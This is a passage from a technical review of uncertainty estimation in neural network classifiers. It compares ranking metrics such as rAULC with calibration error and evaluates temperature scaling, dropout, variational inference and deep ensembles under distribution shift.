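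*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes an area called AUGRC, which for ordinary classification errors is the same as the area under the error-retention curve. It depends only on AUROC and the accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

For the ten predictions this is 0.28 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.195.

All these areas depend on accuracy as well as ranking quality. With the accuracies that Li and colleagues measured for the frozen ResNet-50, a random order would have an AUGRC of 0.0075 on upright digits, while even a perfect order would have 0.101 at 60°, more than ten times worse. Malinin and colleagues want a measure to combine the two, because they consider a model's robustness and its uncertainty equally important. The combination can still mislead someone interested only in the uncertainty score. In the tests by Mucsányi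 and colleagues, two evidential methods, which predict a distribution over class probabilities, had the best AUROC for detecting errors but lost this lead on the area under the accuracy-coverage curve because they classified fewer images correctly.

### The lift curve and rAULC

Postels and colleagues introduced rAULC to reduce the advantage of more accurate models. Their lift curve takes the accuracy of the k least uncertain predictions and divides it by the overall accuracy. A random order gives about 1 at every k, so the area under the lift curve (AULC) subtracts 1:

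AULC = −1 + (1/N) Σ (accuracy of the k least uncertain predictions / overall accuracy)

where the sum runs over k from 1 to N. The relative version divides this by the best possible value:

rAULC = AULC / AULC of a perfect order

The ten predictions have an AULC of 0.681/0.5 − 1 = 0.362. The perfect order gives 0.823/0.5 − 1 = 0.646, so rAULC is 0.362/0.646 = 0.56.

The division by overall accuracy cancels in the ratio, which leaves

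rAULC = (mean accuracy − overall accuracy) / (perfect mean accuracy − overall accuracy)

or (0.681 − 0.5) / (0.823 − 0.5). Thus rAULC is the improvement over a random order as a share of the largest possible improvement. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a study of language models, lists a measure that scales the risk-coverage curve in the same way, between random rejection and a perfect order.

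E-AURC also corrects for accuracy, by subtracting the perfect AURC from the measured one, which gives 0.319 − 0.177 = 0.142 here. E-AURC and rAULC can rank networks differently. On a large test set, a network with 99% accuracy and an rAULC of 0.2 has an E-AURC of 0.008, while one with 60% accuracy and an rAULC of 0.9 has 0.031. The first has the better (lower) E-AURC because its AURC has little room to improve, while the second has the better rAULC because its ranking achieves most of the possible improvement over a random ranking.

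The name "lift curve" also has an older meaning. Postels and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Vuk and Curk that relates the lift chart to the ROC curve. *Improving Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2020) describes a version whose height is the share of all positive cases found so far. The area under this version is a simple function of AUROC and the share of positives. If correct predictions are treated as the positive cases, dividing the height by the share of predictions kept gives the curve of Postels and colleagues. This division gives the first few predictions much more influence.

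### Instability at high accuracy

The best possible AULC has a simple form for a large test set with accuracy a. Let q be the share of predictions kept:

1. While q is at most a, a perfect order keeps only correct predictions, so the accuracy is 1.
2. For larger q, it has already included all the correct predictions, so the accuracy is a/q.
3. The mean accuracy over all q from 0 to 1 is a + ∫ (a/q) dq, with the integral running from a to 1. This equals a − a·ln(a).
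4. Dividing by a and subtracting 1 gives −ln(a).

For a = 0.5, the best possible AULC is 0.693, compared with 0.646 for the ten predictions, where N is small. At the frozen ResNet-50's accuracies, it is 0.015 for upright digits, 0.598 at 60° and 1.070 at 100°. As accuracy approaches 1, the best possible AULC approaches zero, and rAULC becomes the ratio of two very small numbers.

The position of a single error can then change the result completely. An error at rank j adds 1/k to the error rate of every set of k predictions that includes it. Its total contribution is 1/j + … + 1/N, or roughly ln(N/j), which is large only near the top of the order. This table shows the effect for 1,000 predictions of which one is wrong:

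| Rank of the error, from most to least confident | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −6.49 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −1.31 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The maximum rAULC is 1, but the minimum falls without limit as accuracy approaches 1. If the error's position in the ranking is random, the average rAULC is still zero, because a few very negative values offset many moderately positive ones.

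rAULC is less noisy when there are more errors. At high accuracy, the rAULC of a random order varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√E, where E is the number of errors. A classifier with 98.5% accuracy on 10,000 digits makes 150 errors, so the standard deviation is about 0.08. At 99.9% accuracy, it would make only 10 errors and the standard deviation would be about 0.32, which makes most comparisons between methods on upright digits meaningless. Experimenters should therefore report the number of errors next to rAULC.

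The emphasis on the top ranks also matters at moderate accuracy. Suppose the five wrong predictions among ten have ranks 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10 instead of 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. AUROC is 0.72 in both cases, but rAULC falls from 0.56 to 0.20 because the most confident prediction is now wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* criticizes AURC for giving such errors too much weight. AUGRC weights an error at rank j roughly in proportion to 1 − j/N, which limits the effect of even the most confident error.

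Like log loss, rAULC weights confident errors heavily. This suits a system that acts without a human check, but it also means a few mislabelled images or upside-down 6s can lower the rAULC of a good uncertainty score.

### Why rAULC and ECE can disagree

Any strictly increasing change to a score preserves the order of the predictions, so it leaves AUROC and rAULC unchanged, but it can change ECE greatly. For example, replacing each confidence c in the ten predictions with 0.49 + c/100 puts all the confidences just below 0.5 and, with ten bins of width 0.1, lowers ECE from 0.366 to 0.002. Using 0.99 + c/100 instead puts them all just below 1 and raises ECE to 0.498. rAULC is still 0.56 in both cases.

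Perfectly calibrated networks can also differ widely in how well their confidence ranks errors. If a network makes half its predictions with a confidence of 0.6 and half with 0.4, and its accuracy in each half equals its confidence, its true calibration error is zero and its rAULC on a large test set is 0.20. If the confidences are instead 0.9 and 0.1 (the lowest possible confidence with ten classes) and accuracy still matches them, the calibration error is again zero, but rAULC is 0.80.

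Temperature scaling comes close to being a strictly increasing change, but with more than two classes it can reorder images. Consider two images in a three-class task:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, −10) | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 0.909 | 0.691 |

The first image has one strong competing class, and the second has two weaker ones. Raising the temperature T gives every competing class more probability, so the second image's confidence falls more and ends up below the first's. With two classes, confidence depends only on the absolute logit difference divided by T, so changing T cannot change the order.

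Such swaps had little overall effect in the ImageNet tests of Mucsányi and colleagues. Temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE but left the AUROC for detecting errors about the same. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity, but AUROC stayed almost constant for nearly all methods. On CIFAR-10-C, AUROC fell along with accuracy. Ranking quality can therefore stay nearly constant under a shift that sharply lowers accuracy, but not on every dataset.

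A hospital that always rereads the fifth of its scans with the most uncertain predictions only needs a score that ranks scans well by their chance of error. If it instead rereads any scan with more than a 5% chance of error, it needs probabilities that are accurate near 95% confidence. A fixed cutoff can also fail with a score that is not a probability, even when the ranking is good. Suppose the hospital chooses a log-density cutoff so that a fifth of its old scans fall below it, and a new scanner then lowers every log-density by 500. The new scans are ranked as well as before, but almost all of them may fall below the cutoff and be reread.

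In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) question whether either kind of measure identifies the most useful model. They studied yes-or-no decisions in which the two kinds of error, such as treating a healthy patient and missing a disease, cause different amounts of harm. A measure is decision-aligned if it ranks models by their average benefit for some weighting of the possible amounts of harm. The Brier score and log loss are decision-aligned, while ECE, the area under the retention curve and error detection are not. Each patient contributes separately to the benefit, but the effect of changing one prediction on ECE or a ranking measure depends on all the other predictions.

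### Pooling angles or severities

A ranking measure compares predictions with one another, so its value depends on which predictions are included. Postels and colleagues calculate AUROC and rAULC both on all severities of a corruption pooled with the clean test images and on each severity separately. They use the pooled values to compare methods and the separate values to show how each method's scores change with severity. For MNIST digits rotated from 0° to 180° in steps of 20°, they plot rAULC over all the angles together.

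A value pooled over all angles can be high even if the uncertainty score does not separate correct predictions from errors at any single angle. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of upright digits, classified with an accuracy of 0.98, and strongly rotated digits, classified with an accuracy of 0.20. If the score detects only rotation, it ranks all upright digits before all rotated ones but orders the digits randomly within each group, where rAULC is therefore 0 and AUROC is 0.5.

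For the pooled set, overall accuracy is 0.59. Keeping up to half of the digits gives an accuracy of 0.98, and keeping a larger share q gives 0.20 + 0.39/q. The mean over all q is

0.49 + 0.10 + 0.39 · ln(2) ≈ 0.860

which exceeds the overall accuracy by 0.270. A perfect order would exceed it by −0.59 · ln(0.59) ≈ 0.311, so the pooled rAULC is 0.270/0.311 ≈ 0.87. The pooled AUROC is 0.90.

Pooling can also hide good ranking within each group. Suppose an uncertainty score orders the upright digits perfectly and the rotated digits perfectly, but is lower for every rotated digit than for every upright one. Then rAULC is 1 for each group and −0.34 for the pooled set.

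The effect is also large with realistic accuracies. Across the eleven angles from 0° to 100° at which Li and colleagues tested the frozen ResNet-50, overall accuracy is 67%. Ranking the pooled images by rotation angle alone would give an rAULC of about 0.74. A method with a pooled rAULC of 0.7 on this test may therefore have learned only to recognize tilted digits. Experimenters can easily calculate this baseline for any rotation test because they know all the angles.

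There is still a good argument for pooling, because a deployed classifier receives ordinary and shifted images together without being told which are which. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos et al., 2022) evaluates models on a joint set of both for this reason. A score that separates rotated digits from upright ones is useful in that setting, because sending all the rotated digits to a person would prevent most of the errors. But the pooled value depends on the proportion of shifted images. If 90% of the digits in the two-group example were upright, it would be 0.80 instead of 0.87.

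Experimenters should report both the pooled and separate values. The pooled value measures how well the score works on a stated mixture of images, while the separate values measure how well it finds errors among images with the same amount of shift. A high pooled value with separate values near zero indicates that the score mainly detects the shift.

### The dispute over the word "calibration"

Postels and colleagues call AUROC and rAULC calibration metrics, and Durasov and colleagues follow them, but neither one measures whether the stated confidence is right. A score with an rAULC of 0.56 can have an ECE near zero or near 0.5, so calling it "well calibrated" can mislead a reader who knows the standard definition.

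Postels and colleagues anticipate this objection. They describe the ability to separate correct from wrong predictions as a "relaxation of calibrated probabilities", because it does not depend on the absolute values of the score. This is partly right. If a classifier is calibrated, predictions with higher confidence are correct more often. Keeping only the most confident ones then cannot lower accuracy on a large test set, so rAULC cannot be negative. They report a slightly negative value, −0.038, for a density score on simulated driving scenes, so a calibrated confidence could not rank those predictions in the same order.

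The relaxed condition is also useful in practice because, if accuracy rises steadily with a score, some increasing curve converts the score into calibrated probabilities. Labelled images from the same population are enough to estimate that curve. Under a new shift, however, the right curve may be different, and rAULC does not measure whether it has changed.

The argument supports using the sign of rAULC, but not its size, as a relaxed test of calibration. The two calibrated networks with rAULCs of 0.20 and 0.80 differ only in how well their confidences separate correct from wrong predictions. The size of rAULC is therefore closer to the resolution term of the Brier score than to its reliability term, and "ranking quality" is a more accurate name for what it measures.

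Papers differ on whether ranking counts as part of calibration. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* puts the two in separate categories. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, list both AURC and ECE as calibration metrics for image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. They compared seven general-purpose ways of altering the training images. Three of these slightly improved AURC but worsened ECE, so under that terminology calibration improved by one metric and worsened by the other.

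## Temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles compared

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence of a single trained network. Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles instead average the predictions of several networks, or of several random variants of one network. The average is less confident where those predictions disagree, and they tend to disagree more as images become less like the training images. Averaging usually improves calibration under strong shift, but it can make well calibrated networks underconfident.

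### How each method forms a prediction

The averaging methods all use the same formula:

p(y | x) = (1/M) · Σ p(y | x, w_m)

Here w_m is one set of network weights, the sum runs over M such sets, and p(y | x, w_m) is the probability the network with those weights assigns to class y for image x. The methods differ in how they obtain the weights.

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The trained networks have different weights even if they are about equally accurate. At test time, each network computes class probabilities for the image, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of these probabilities.

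Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and most users turn it off for testing. With Monte Carlo dropout, the user leaves it on, passes the same image through the network M times with different units switched off each time, and averages the M outputs.

Variational inference comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data, and updates it to a posterior, which favours weights that fit the training data:

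p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

The ideal prediction would average over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability, but nobody can compute this for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q. In the common "mean-field" version, q gives each weight its own mean and standard deviation and treats the weights as independent. Training adjusts these means and standard deviations to maximize

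E_q[log p(data | w)] − KL(q, prior)

The first term measures how well, on average, weights drawn from q fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as q moves away from the prior. To classify an image, one draws M sets of weights from q and averages the probabilities they produce. Stochastic variational inference estimates the objective from random draws and small batches of data, which makes the method feasible for neural networks.

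Last-layer variants apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The earlier layers run once per image, and only the last layer, which takes little compute, runs M times. But all M predictions use the same features. If a rotated digit has the same features as an upright one, each of the M versions of the last layer gives both images the same prediction.

Ovadia and colleagues compare the costs of these methods, which for M predictions per image are roughly as follows:

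| Method | Passes through the full network | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 network |
| Last-layer variants | 1 | about 1 network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | M | 1 network |
| Variational inference | M | 2 networks |
| Deep ensemble | M | M networks |

Variational inference stores two numbers per weight, the mean and the standard deviation.

### Three networks and a rotated 4

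Suppose three separately trained networks classify an upright 4 and the same digit turned by 60°. The table shows the probabilities they assign:

| | Upright: "4" | Rotated: "4" | Rotated: "7" | Rotated: "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Network B | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Network C | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The networks agree on the upright digit, and the ensemble is as confident as its members. On the rotated digit, the members' mean confidence is 0.82, but they predict three different classes, and the ensemble's confidence is 0.40.

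Temperature scaling cannot make this distinction. If network A divides its remaining probability on the upright digit equally between "7" and "2", a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence on the rotated digit from 0.90 to 0.68. The same temperature also lowers its confidence on the upright digit from 0.98 to 0.83, although networks rarely misread upright digits.

An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the mean confidence of its members, and it equals that mean only if all members share a top class. Averaging does not help when all members make the same error. If all three networks classify an upside-down 6 as a 9 with 0.98 confidence, the ensemble does too.

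### The 2019 benchmark on rotated digits

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods: an uncorrected network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, stochastic variational inference, the two last-layer variants, and ensembles of ten networks. Except on ImageNet, they tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for each method to maximize the log-likelihood on unshifted held-out images, so the tuning could not favour methods that happened to suit the shifted test sets.

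The MNIST tests used both rotated digits and digits shifted sideways, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. Dropout and variational inference averaged 300 predictions per image.

Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits but clearly the best Brier score under strong shift. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on upright digits, but under shift nearly every other method except the uncorrected network had a better Brier score. Ovadia and colleagues published these results as curves, without a table of values for each angle.

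The curves also show that variational inference was the least confident method, which explains part of its lead. On images rotated by 100°, the frozen ResNet-50 of Li and colleagues was right 34.3% of the time. At that accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.9 gives a top-class Brier score of 0.54, and a constant confidence of 0.6 gives 0.29. A method can therefore improve its Brier score a lot under strong shift by lowering its confidence on every image, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish the digits it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.

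Ovadia and colleagues point out that variational inference was also the most accurate method among predictions above a high confidence threshold, which matters for a system that acts only on confident predictions. But lowering confidence uniformly would usually raise this accuracy too, since only the safest predictions would still pass the threshold. A ranking measure at each angle would have shown whether the method separated right answers from wrong ones.

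On Not-MNIST, the set without digits, most methods still gave high confidence, while variational inference spread its probability more widely.

### Corrupted photographs

For CIFAR-10 they trained 20-layer ResNets, and for ImageNet 50-layer ones. They tested both on 16 corruptions at five severities, which makes 80 corrupted test sets for each. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over these sets:

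| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
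| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling does better here than its reputation suggests, cutting the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by more than half with a temperature fitted only on clean images. It is weaker at the upper quartile, where ECE is still 0.180.

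The ensemble's advantage is also largest at the upper quartile. On the easier CIFAR-10 sets it is slightly worse than both temperature scaling and dropout, and at the median it matches dropout. On ImageNet, its upper-quartile ECE is 0.053, below the median for temperature scaling. Still, the ensemble's ECE is 0.11 or more on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, so none of the methods stays calibrated under strong shift.

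The last-layer variants hardly improve on the uncorrected network, except for last-layer dropout on ImageNet. This fits the idea that much of the useful disagreement arises in the earlier layers, though the experiment did not test this directly.

Variational inference no longer led when the images were photographs. On CIFAR-10 it had a worse ECE than temperature scaling but a better Brier score. The networks compared were not quite the same, because Ovadia and colleagues could not simply convert the whole ResNet to variational inference. They made only one layer in each block variational, removed batch normalization and changed the activation function. They report no full variational network for ImageNet and describe the method as difficult to get to work on larger datasets.

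They conclude that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling. That holds for ECE, but their tables show the opposite for the Brier score on ImageNet, where the median was 0.754 for dropout, 0.726 for temperature scaling and 0.733 for the uncorrected network. Dropout brought confidence closer to accuracy on average but made the predictions as a whole less informative. Ensembles did best on both measures, with a median Brier score of 0.667. The paper's formula divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but these scores are too high for that, so they must be sums over the classes without the division.

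### Is it only the extra capacity?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors in each convolutional layer. At medium and high severity, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals, with or without dropout.

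The control is convincing but limited. It covered only one dataset, and doubling the filters throughout a network roughly quadruples its weights, which is still fewer than ten networks have. However, a second result supports the same conclusion. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five members, although ensembles of up to 50 improved a little further. If total size were what mattered, we would expect a fourfold increase in a single network to bring at least some of the gain.

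### Text and advertising data

The ranking of the methods was less stable outside images. In the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a recurrent network to sort newsgroup messages into ten topics, then added messages from ten other topics to the test. They call these added messages shifted data, but the messages are out-of-distribution, so the test cannot measure calibration. Only the ensemble consistently spread its probabilities more widely on the new topics. Both last-layer variants gave more confident wrong answers than the uncorrected network.

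The advertising data come from a competition by the company Criteo and contain 37 million records of online advertisements. The task is to predict whether a user clicks. To create a shift, the experimenters replaced each categorical feature, such as a code for a website, with a random value at a chosen probability. These are the medians over the shifted sets:

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
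| Uncorrected network | 0.097 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.391 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.373 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.100 | 0.366 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.127 | 0.396 |
| Variational inference | 0.254 | 0.512 |

Temperature scaling made both measures worse than no correction did. The network may have been slightly underconfident on the held-out data, in which case the fitted temperature would have raised its confidence and added to any overconfidence caused by the shift. This is a guess, because Ovadia and colleagues do not report the temperature.

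Full variational inference failed on this task even before the shift became strong. The ensemble had the best median Brier score but no advantage in ECE. When the experimenters randomized more than about 60% of the features, dropout overtook it on the Brier score as well. It is therefore fair to say that ensembles win under shift in the image experiments, but not across the whole benchmark.

### Ensembles with worse calibration than their members

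Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence whether or not the members were overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, argue that ensembles therefore do not improve calibration as such, and only appear to because the members in most experiments are overconfident.

A small example shows how calibrated members can produce a miscalibrated ensemble. Suppose two networks choose between two equally common classes. Each is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8, so both are perfectly calibrated. If they make their errors independently, there are two cases:

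1. They disagree in 32% of cases. The averaged probabilities are 0.5 each, and picking either class is right half the time, so the ensemble is calibrated here.
2. They agree in the other 68%. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all cases and both wrong in 4%, so the shared answer is right with probability 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94. The average confidence is still 0.8.

The ensemble is underconfident by 0.14 whenever its members agree, because averaging does not count two independent opinions as stronger evidence than one.

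Rahaman and Thiery prove a general version for two classes. They measure overconfidence by a score called DC, the squared error of the probabilities minus the error that the probabilities themselves imply. It is positive for overconfident networks, zero for calibrated ones and negative for underconfident ones. For K equally weighted networks,

DC(average) = mean DC of the members − (1/K²) · Σ E[(p_i − p_j)²]

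where the sum runs over all pairs of networks i and j. The subtracted term is never negative and grows with disagreement. As soon as two calibrated members differ, the ensemble is underconfident.

Their results for ResNets trained on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, and tested without any shift, agree with this:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 0.411 |
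| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.308 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.331 |
| Ensemble first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members first more than doubles the ensemble's ECE. This is partly because the ensemble's accuracy is 7.6 points higher than that of its members, so it would be underconfident even if its confidence were the same as theirs.

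The remedy is to average the members' predictions first, then fit one temperature to the average. In all of their experiments, the best temperature was below 1, which raised the ensemble's confidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes, from theory and tests on CIFAR-100, that the ensemble needs its own calibration even if its members are calibrated. Choosing a single temperature for all members so that their average is calibrated works about as well, an observation by Rahaman and Thiery that *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms.

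Calibrating ensemble members before averaging them can still help when they are of different kinds. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) averaged a standard network with one trained to be robust. They first calibrated both on unshifted data, because a much more confident network dominates the average even when it is less reliable. Over eleven datasets with natural shifts, the pair averaged 74.5% accuracy, against 72.3% for the robust network alone. Accuracy improved, but Kumar and colleagues note that networks calibrated this way are usually very miscalibrated under shift.

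Dropout has the same side effect. When Rahaman and Thiery trained CIFAR-100 networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, averaging predictions from Monte Carlo dropout raised ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that averaging 20 dropout passes instead of using one raised ECE on its test set from 0.090 to 0.139, while the Brier score improved slightly from 0.045 to 0.043.

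These findings are compatible with the 2019 benchmark, because most of the tests used unshifted images, on which ensemble members may already be well calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery found that overconfidence increases with an image's distance from the training set, so averaging has more to correct on images further away. The ensemble's slightly higher ECE on the easier CIFAR-10 sets could come from the same underconfidence, although Ovadia and colleagues do not report whether the ensemble was underconfident or overconfident there.

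Rahaman and Thiery also ran one test under shift, on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, using networks trained with mixup on only 1,000 images. The single networks had an ECE of 6.6%, their ensemble 15.1%, and the ensemble with a temperature fitted afterwards 1.7%. Temperature scaling worked very well here, but the shift was mild, lowering the ensemble's accuracy only from around 70% on clean images to about 65%.

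It is less clear whether an ensemble with a temperature below 1 keeps its advantage when accuracy collapses, but the example of the three networks suggests that it may. A temperature of 0.5 squares the averaged probabilities before rescaling them, yet this raises the confidence on the rotated 4 only from 0.40 to 0.47. When members disagree this much, even a strong correction increases confidence only slightly.

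### When accurate Bayesian averaging fails

Dropout and variational inference are rough approximations to the Bayesian average. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show that a more accurate approximation often does much worse under shift than an ordinary network. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that samples weights from close to the true posterior. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian average of 20-layer ResNets had an accuracy of 44%, against 69% for one ordinary network, although the Bayesian average was more than five points better on clean images.

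Their explanation starts from pixels that never change. The corners of MNIST images are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect during training:

1. The data contain no information about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior.
2. Each sampled network therefore has random values there.
3. If noise lights up the corners of a test image, the random weights pass on a random signal.

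For example, in a fully connected network whose prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 corner pixels with a brightness of 1 add a random signal with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit in the first layer. Ordinary training avoids this because weight decay pushes weights that do not help the fit towards zero, so the corner pixels no longer affect the network's output.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training images. For convolutional networks, the problem arises when such a sum is constant across all the small patches that the first layer processes. Noise breaks these regularities, while rotation, shearing, scaling and translation mostly preserve them. The Bayesian networks were most robust to these last four shifts in the experiments.

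Rotated digits are thus an easy test for Bayesian methods, and so are translated digits, the other MNIST shift in the 2019 benchmark. This may partly explain why variational inference did well there, though Izmailov and colleagues did not examine that benchmark's networks.

Deep ensembles escape the problem because each member is an ordinary network that ignores the constant directions. Monte Carlo dropout stays close to ordinary training too. Mean-field variational inference escapes in part. It treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent a combination of weights that is free to vary while the individual weights are not. It can represent a single free weight, however, so always-black pixels remain a weak point. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a fully connected network on corrupted MNIST digits:

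| Accuracy | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 70.6% | 50.6% | 86.7% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 62.5% | 68.9% | 82.2% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 43.2% | 22.3% | 82.1% |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the accurately computed Bayesian average suffered more in accuracy than in calibration. Its ECE was better on average than that of a single ordinary network, but much worse than an ensemble's at high severity. For impulse noise and pixelation at the highest severity, its ECE was worse than even the single network's.

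Defenders of Bayesian methods can blame the prior. Izmailov and colleagues tried a prior that allows little variation along directions in which the training images do not vary. Bayesian networks with this prior matched ensembles in ECE and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse than a single ordinary network under some corruptions, such as changed contrast. The sampling method is so slow that most of these experiments used small networks. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that dropout and ensembles do well under shift because they approximate the exact Bayesian answer.

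### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated part of the 2019 protocol with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They left out temperature scaling and variational inference but added BatchEnsemble, a cheap substitute for an ensemble. Its members share one large set of weights, and each member rescales these with a few numbers of its own. The shifted results are for corruptions at the highest severity, averaged over five training runs:

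| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, shifted | Accuracy, shifted | Disagreement, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 55.8% | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 54.7% | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 57.5% | 0.176 |

The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures disagreement among the predictions being averaged and is zero if they are all identical. ECE falls as disagreement rises. Since the deep ensemble and dropout are almost equally accurate, their difference in ECE must come from their confidences. The ensemble's disagreement was only 0.037 on clean images, so it increased almost fivefold under shift, as in the example of the three networks.

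BatchEnsemble fails because its members are nearly identical. In a separate test on MNIST, their predictions almost never differed. Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that BatchEnsemble's inventors got better results with larger networks and longer training, and attribute most of the difference to scale.

The methods rank in the same order in this test as in 2019, and the main limitation is also the same. A deep ensemble improves on a single network, but with an ECE of 0.206 at 57.5% accuracy, its confidences are still too unreliable to accept as stated.

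*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that classify satellite images. Under moderately heavy artificial cloud, a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles of small classifiers trained on a pretrained model's features reduced the calibration error only partly. A Gaussian process as the last layer did better under heavy cloud, roughly halving the signed error at comparable accuracy. In the 2019 benchmark, a Gaussian process as the last layer did no better than the other last-layer variants, so its benefit seems to depend on the features it receives.

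The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard but adds that their lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

One result outside image classification suggests that the lead may also depend on the strength of the shift. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) estimates treatment effects and measures how closely each method's uncertainty follows the size of its errors. Under strong shift, the rank correlation was 0.83 for an ensemble of five and 0.45 for dropout. Under mild shift, it was 0.04 for the ensemble and 0.42 for dropout, probably because the five networks had learned nearly the same function and no longer disagreed, which left the ensemble with little information about its errors. The study tested ranking quality on simulated shifts in a regression task, so the result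 may not carry over to images.

It is least clear how variational inference compares with the other methods. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) disputes the view that it works only on small problems, and tests a newer training procedure, IVON, on networks of various widths and depths. A fair comparison would test networks trained with IVON and a deep ensemble on both the rotated digits and the corrupted photographs, with a single temperature fitted to each method's averaged predictions.

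## Methods that estimate uncertainty in one forward pass

A deep ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as one network, which can make it too slow for a car that has to classify every frame from its camera. Deterministic uncertainty methods are designed to provide equally useful uncertainty estimates with a single network whose weights are fixed. They train the network so that its features preserve evidence that an image is unfamiliar, then calculate an uncertainty score from those features. Several detect out-of-distribution images well, but most are worse than ensembles at ranking shifted images by how likely the network is to misclassify them, and some are worse than ordinary softmax.

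### Features that preserve distances

One way to prevent feature collapse, where an unfamiliar image gets the same features as a familiar one, is to require that distances between features roughly match distances between images:

a · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ b · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here f(x) is the features of image x, and a and b are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the image from causing a large change in its features.

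A gradient penalty encourages this during training. It adds a term to the loss,

λ · (‖gradient of the output with respect to the image‖ − 1)²

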